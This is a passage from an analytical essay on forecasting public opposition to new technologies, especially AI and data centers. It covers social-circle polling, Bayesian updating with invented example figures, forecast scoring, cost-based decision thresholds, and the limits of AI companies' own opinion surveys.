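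Surveys can also ask people about their social contacts. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) asked Americans in 2016 how they would vote and what percentage of their contacts would vote for each candidate. In one poll, the answers about contacts correctly predicted the winner in 77% of states, compared with 61% for the answers about people's own votes. In another poll, the figures were 67% and 65%.

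The answers about contacts also changed earlier. Among 1,263 people whom the researchers followed from August until after the election, reports of how contacts would vote had swung towards Trump by September, while people's own intentions still favored Clinton. More generally, changes in what people reported about their contacts predicted later changes in their own intentions. This is better evidence that one measure changes before another than anything researchers have found in tweets about consumer confidence, although it covers only a few months and one kind of decision.

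*Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, gives three possible reasons: the question gathers information about people who refuse surveys, picks up social pressure on people who are wavering, and lets respondents mention an unpopular view without admitting they hold it. The researchers found that the question improved predictions in eight elections. In Austria in 2024, its predictions missed the parties' vote shares by an average of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 3 for the ordinary question.

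The question isn't always more accurate than asking people about their own intentions. In 2016 it predicted the gap between Clinton and Trump less accurately. In 2020 it suggested that Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College, which Galesic acknowledged was wrong. However, that poll had too few people in each state for good state forecasts.

Nobody seems to have tested the method on a new technology. People may have no idea what their friends think of data centers, so the survey should include a "don't know" option. It should also ask respondents about people they know rather than "the public", since people are poor judges of strangers, as their guesses about toxic Reddit accounts showed.

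### Turn the evidence into a probability

The next step is to combine the evidence into one number. All the inputs in this example are invented.

Suppose that majority opposition forms within two years for 20% of new technologies. This is the base rate, before any evidence about the technology at hand. An online outcry occurs in 80% of the cases that turn and in 40% of those that do not, so its likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. The rule for updating is

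$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}.$$

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The outcry doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a 33% chance (0.5 divided by 1.5). Suppose opposition also rises by at least 8 points between two surveys with the same wording. If that happens in 50% of cases where opinion turns and 10% of cases where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 5 (50% divided by 10%). The odds then rise to 2.5, which is a chance of about 71%.

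Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that an outcry makes a survey shift no more likely, both among technologies the public turns against and among those it does not. That is often false. A widely reported accident can produce angry posts and a worse poll in the same week, and an analyst who counts both at full strength counts the accident twice.

| Technologies | Public turns | Public does not turn | Chance of turning (%) |
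|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20 |
| With an outcry | 160 | 320 | 33 |
| With an outcry and a survey shift, if the two are unrelated | 80 | 32 | 71 |
| With an outcry and a survey shift, if surveys shift only when there is an outcry | 100 | 80 | 56 |

In the last row, surveys still shift for 100 of the 200 technologies that turn and 80 of the 800 that do not. A shift therefore raises the chance of a turn from 20% to 56%. Every shift comes with an outcry, so seeing the outcry as well leaves the chance at 56%.

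The base rate matters as much as either signal. If only 5% of new technologies lose public support, the same two signals, treated as independent, imply about a 34% chance that this one will. Nobody knows the true rate, because people forget most of the campaigns that failed. A team could estimate it by listing new products from old trade magazines, without knowing what the public later thought of them, and then checking which drew an outcry and which lost public support. The count should also include technologies that launched without an outcry, which in the example have only an 8% chance of losing support.

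The team should record each forecast with its date and reasons, and score it later. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 71% forecast that the public will turn against a technology scores 0.08 if it does and 0.50 if it does not. One result proves little, but after thirty or forty forecasts the team can see whether it did better than it would have by always giving the base rate or always predicting no change. If it didn't, it should give online reactions less weight.

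### When to give an outcry more weight

A likelihood ratio of 2 is an average over very different outcries. The earlier cases suggest some signs that should raise or lower it for a particular outcry.

| Sign | Weight of the outcry | Case |
|---|---|---|
| It spreads beyond the first group | Higher | Groups opposing data centers multiplied from 142 to 833 in a year as opinion turned |
| Supporters of both parties agree | Higher | Republicans and Democrats both came to oppose local data centers |
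| People see a cost to themselves | Higher | Many voters linked data centers to their electricity bills |
| A triggering event occurs | Higher | Support for nuclear plants fell after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl |
| Users get a clear benefit | Lower | Support for in-vitro fertilisation grew despite demands for a ban on research |

With the same 20% base rate, the team might assign a ratio of 1.2 to an outcry confined to one profession, which gives a chance of 23%, and a ratio of 3 to one that has spread to both parties, which gives 43%. These ratios are also guesses. The team shouldn't assign a separate ratio to each of the five signs and multiply them all, because the signs tend to occur together. For example, a rise in electricity prices costs people in both parties money and helps a protest spread.

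It is easy to misjudge how widely a reaction has spread when a platform repeatedly shows the same accounts, so the team should count new people, places and occupations instead of posts. Geography can also mislead. A company that treated opposition to data centers as a dispute between neighbors would have looked for it in the wrong places.

Agreement across parties is useful because it means the complaint doesn't depend on one party's leaders. In May 2026, 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said in an Economist/YouGov poll that AI was moving too fast, Axios reports. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* likewise describes a significant jump in opposition in both parties. But an outcry in one party can still produce a law in states that party governs.

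If a technology benefits its users, a team should lower its forecast of lost sales more than its forecast of new laws, since many people who find chatbots useful also want the government to regulate AI. The lack of a benefit alone doesn't make people reject a product. American shoppers didn't reject GM food, for example, even though it offered them no clear benefit.

### False alarms and missed warnings

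How high a probability has to be before a team acts depends on what its mistakes would cost. Let $F$ be the cost of taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and $M$ the additional loss from not taking it when the public does turn. The precaution is worthwhile on average if the chance $p$ that the public turns satisfies

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Suppose a company is replacing a popular chatbot. Keeping the old model available would lose $3 million if no backlash came. Retiring it would lose $2 million if one did, because the company could bring the model back within days. (These figures are also invented.) Keeping the old model is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of a backlash is above 60%. A team that estimated 56% would retire it, while a team that counted the outcry twice and arrived at 71% would keep it.

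A data center is much harder to reverse than a software launch. If early talks with residents and a quieter design cost $3 million, and losing the site later would cost $57 million more, the threshold is only 5%. The base rate is enough to justify these precautions, so the company should take them even before anyone reacts online.

Fortune (2026) reports that the largest US technology companies have allocated $725 billion to capital spending this year, mostly for data centers, and that public backlash delayed or blocked at least 75 projects in the first quarter. Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by Axios call public pushback an emerging "binding constraint". Heatmap's polls had already shown majority opposition for six months when OpenAI's chief executive conceded that "clearly, people hate data centers", as Osmonbekov reported in August 2026.

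When a forecast informs a bill, its errors mostly hurt people other than the team that made it. A legislature that reacts to a false alarm may ban something useful, and the ban can last for years if nobody has a strong reason to campaign for its repeal, as with weather modification. If the legislature misses a real warning, people may suffer a harm that the law could have prevented, and legislators may then rush through a worse law after an accident.

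A temporary measure limits the harm from a false alarm because it lapses unless legislators renew it. It also gives pollsters time to repeat their question. But a developer whose financing runs out during a one-year pause still loses as much as it would under a permanent ban.

### How AI companies measure opinion

AI companies now do a lot of opinion research themselves. The largest American survey is the Anthropic Public Record, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% were worried about job losses and 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly, which would make it more useful than a single poll.

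Anthropic reports a sampling error of 0.6 points, but the poll was opt-in, so the true error could be several points. The results also came out about six months after the interviews, and opinion on data centers had changed greatly by then.

About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home, and they were less worried than others about every harm on the list. Anthropic suggests that they may show where mainstream opinion is heading, but adds that their outlook as early adopters probably explains the difference. This is the leading-indicator argument applied to enthusiasts instead of activists, and it needs the same kind of test. The evidence so far is discouraging, because weekly use of language models rose by 13 points between early 2025 and May 2026 while general concern about AI hardly changed. Heavy users also supported government involvement about as much as everyone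 else (74%).

The wording of a company's survey deserves particular attention. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) asked people in 21 countries whether they would rather advance science through AI innovation or protect industries through AI regulation. On average, 58% chose innovation and 41% chose protection, though many people presumably want both. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A policy team might conclude from Google's survey alone that the public is wary of regulation, or from Quinnipiac's alone that almost everybody wants it. Google's survey also used a random sample in only one country, the United States.

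Other projects ask people how AI should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) developed a way to train a language model using public input. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to difficult prompts. A language model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's written rules, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political speech, sexual content and conspiracy theories. In response, OpenAI made some changes to its rules, deferred others and rejected the rest.

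These projects give people some influence over a product, but they don't show whether the public will accept it. OpenAI chose the prompts, and someone who thought the company should not build the model at all could not say so by ranking four of its answers. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a set of interviews by Anthropic, has a similar limit because it covers only users of its chatbot Claude who accepted an invitation. Like online posts, the interviews can reveal reasons that a questionnaire would miss.

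### Critics can be right without a majority

A forecast of public opinion doesn't show whether critics are right. A company has to investigate one user's report that its chatbot encouraged a suicide, even if 95% of people are happy with the product. A popular complaint can also be false, and majority approval doesn't settle whether a company may use an artist's work without permission.

The people who check whether complaints are true should not also forecast public opinion, and an investigation should never be closed because few people are expected to share the complaint. When a complaint concerns a serious harm, the number of people who make it matters mainly as a clue to how often the harm occurs.

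Companies have a motive to dismiss critics as a loud minority, and a survey showing that most people are indifferent makes this easy. A company that pays for the survey also chooses the question, the date and whether to publish. Gizmodo, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI became "more guarded" about publishing unfavorable findings from its economic research. Tom Cunningham, a researcher who left, reportedly wrote that the team had in effect become the company's advocacy arm. That research was on jobs, but companies face the same temptation with surveys of public opinion.

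The opposite mistake is to ignore the surveys. Executives at several leading AI laboratories told Axios they were surprised by the negative opinions of AI, even though Pew Research Center had for years been publishing figures that showed widespread concern.

A company can make its surveys harder to misuse by publishing the questions before the interviews begin, promising to release every result, and letting an outside pollster keep the data. It can also state in advance which result would change its plans. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asks the public to send difficult questions about AI and promises to report what it does about them, including where it falls short. The questions will come from people who choose to write, so counting them won't measure public opinion. But readers will be able to check whether the company acted on a complaint that few people shared.
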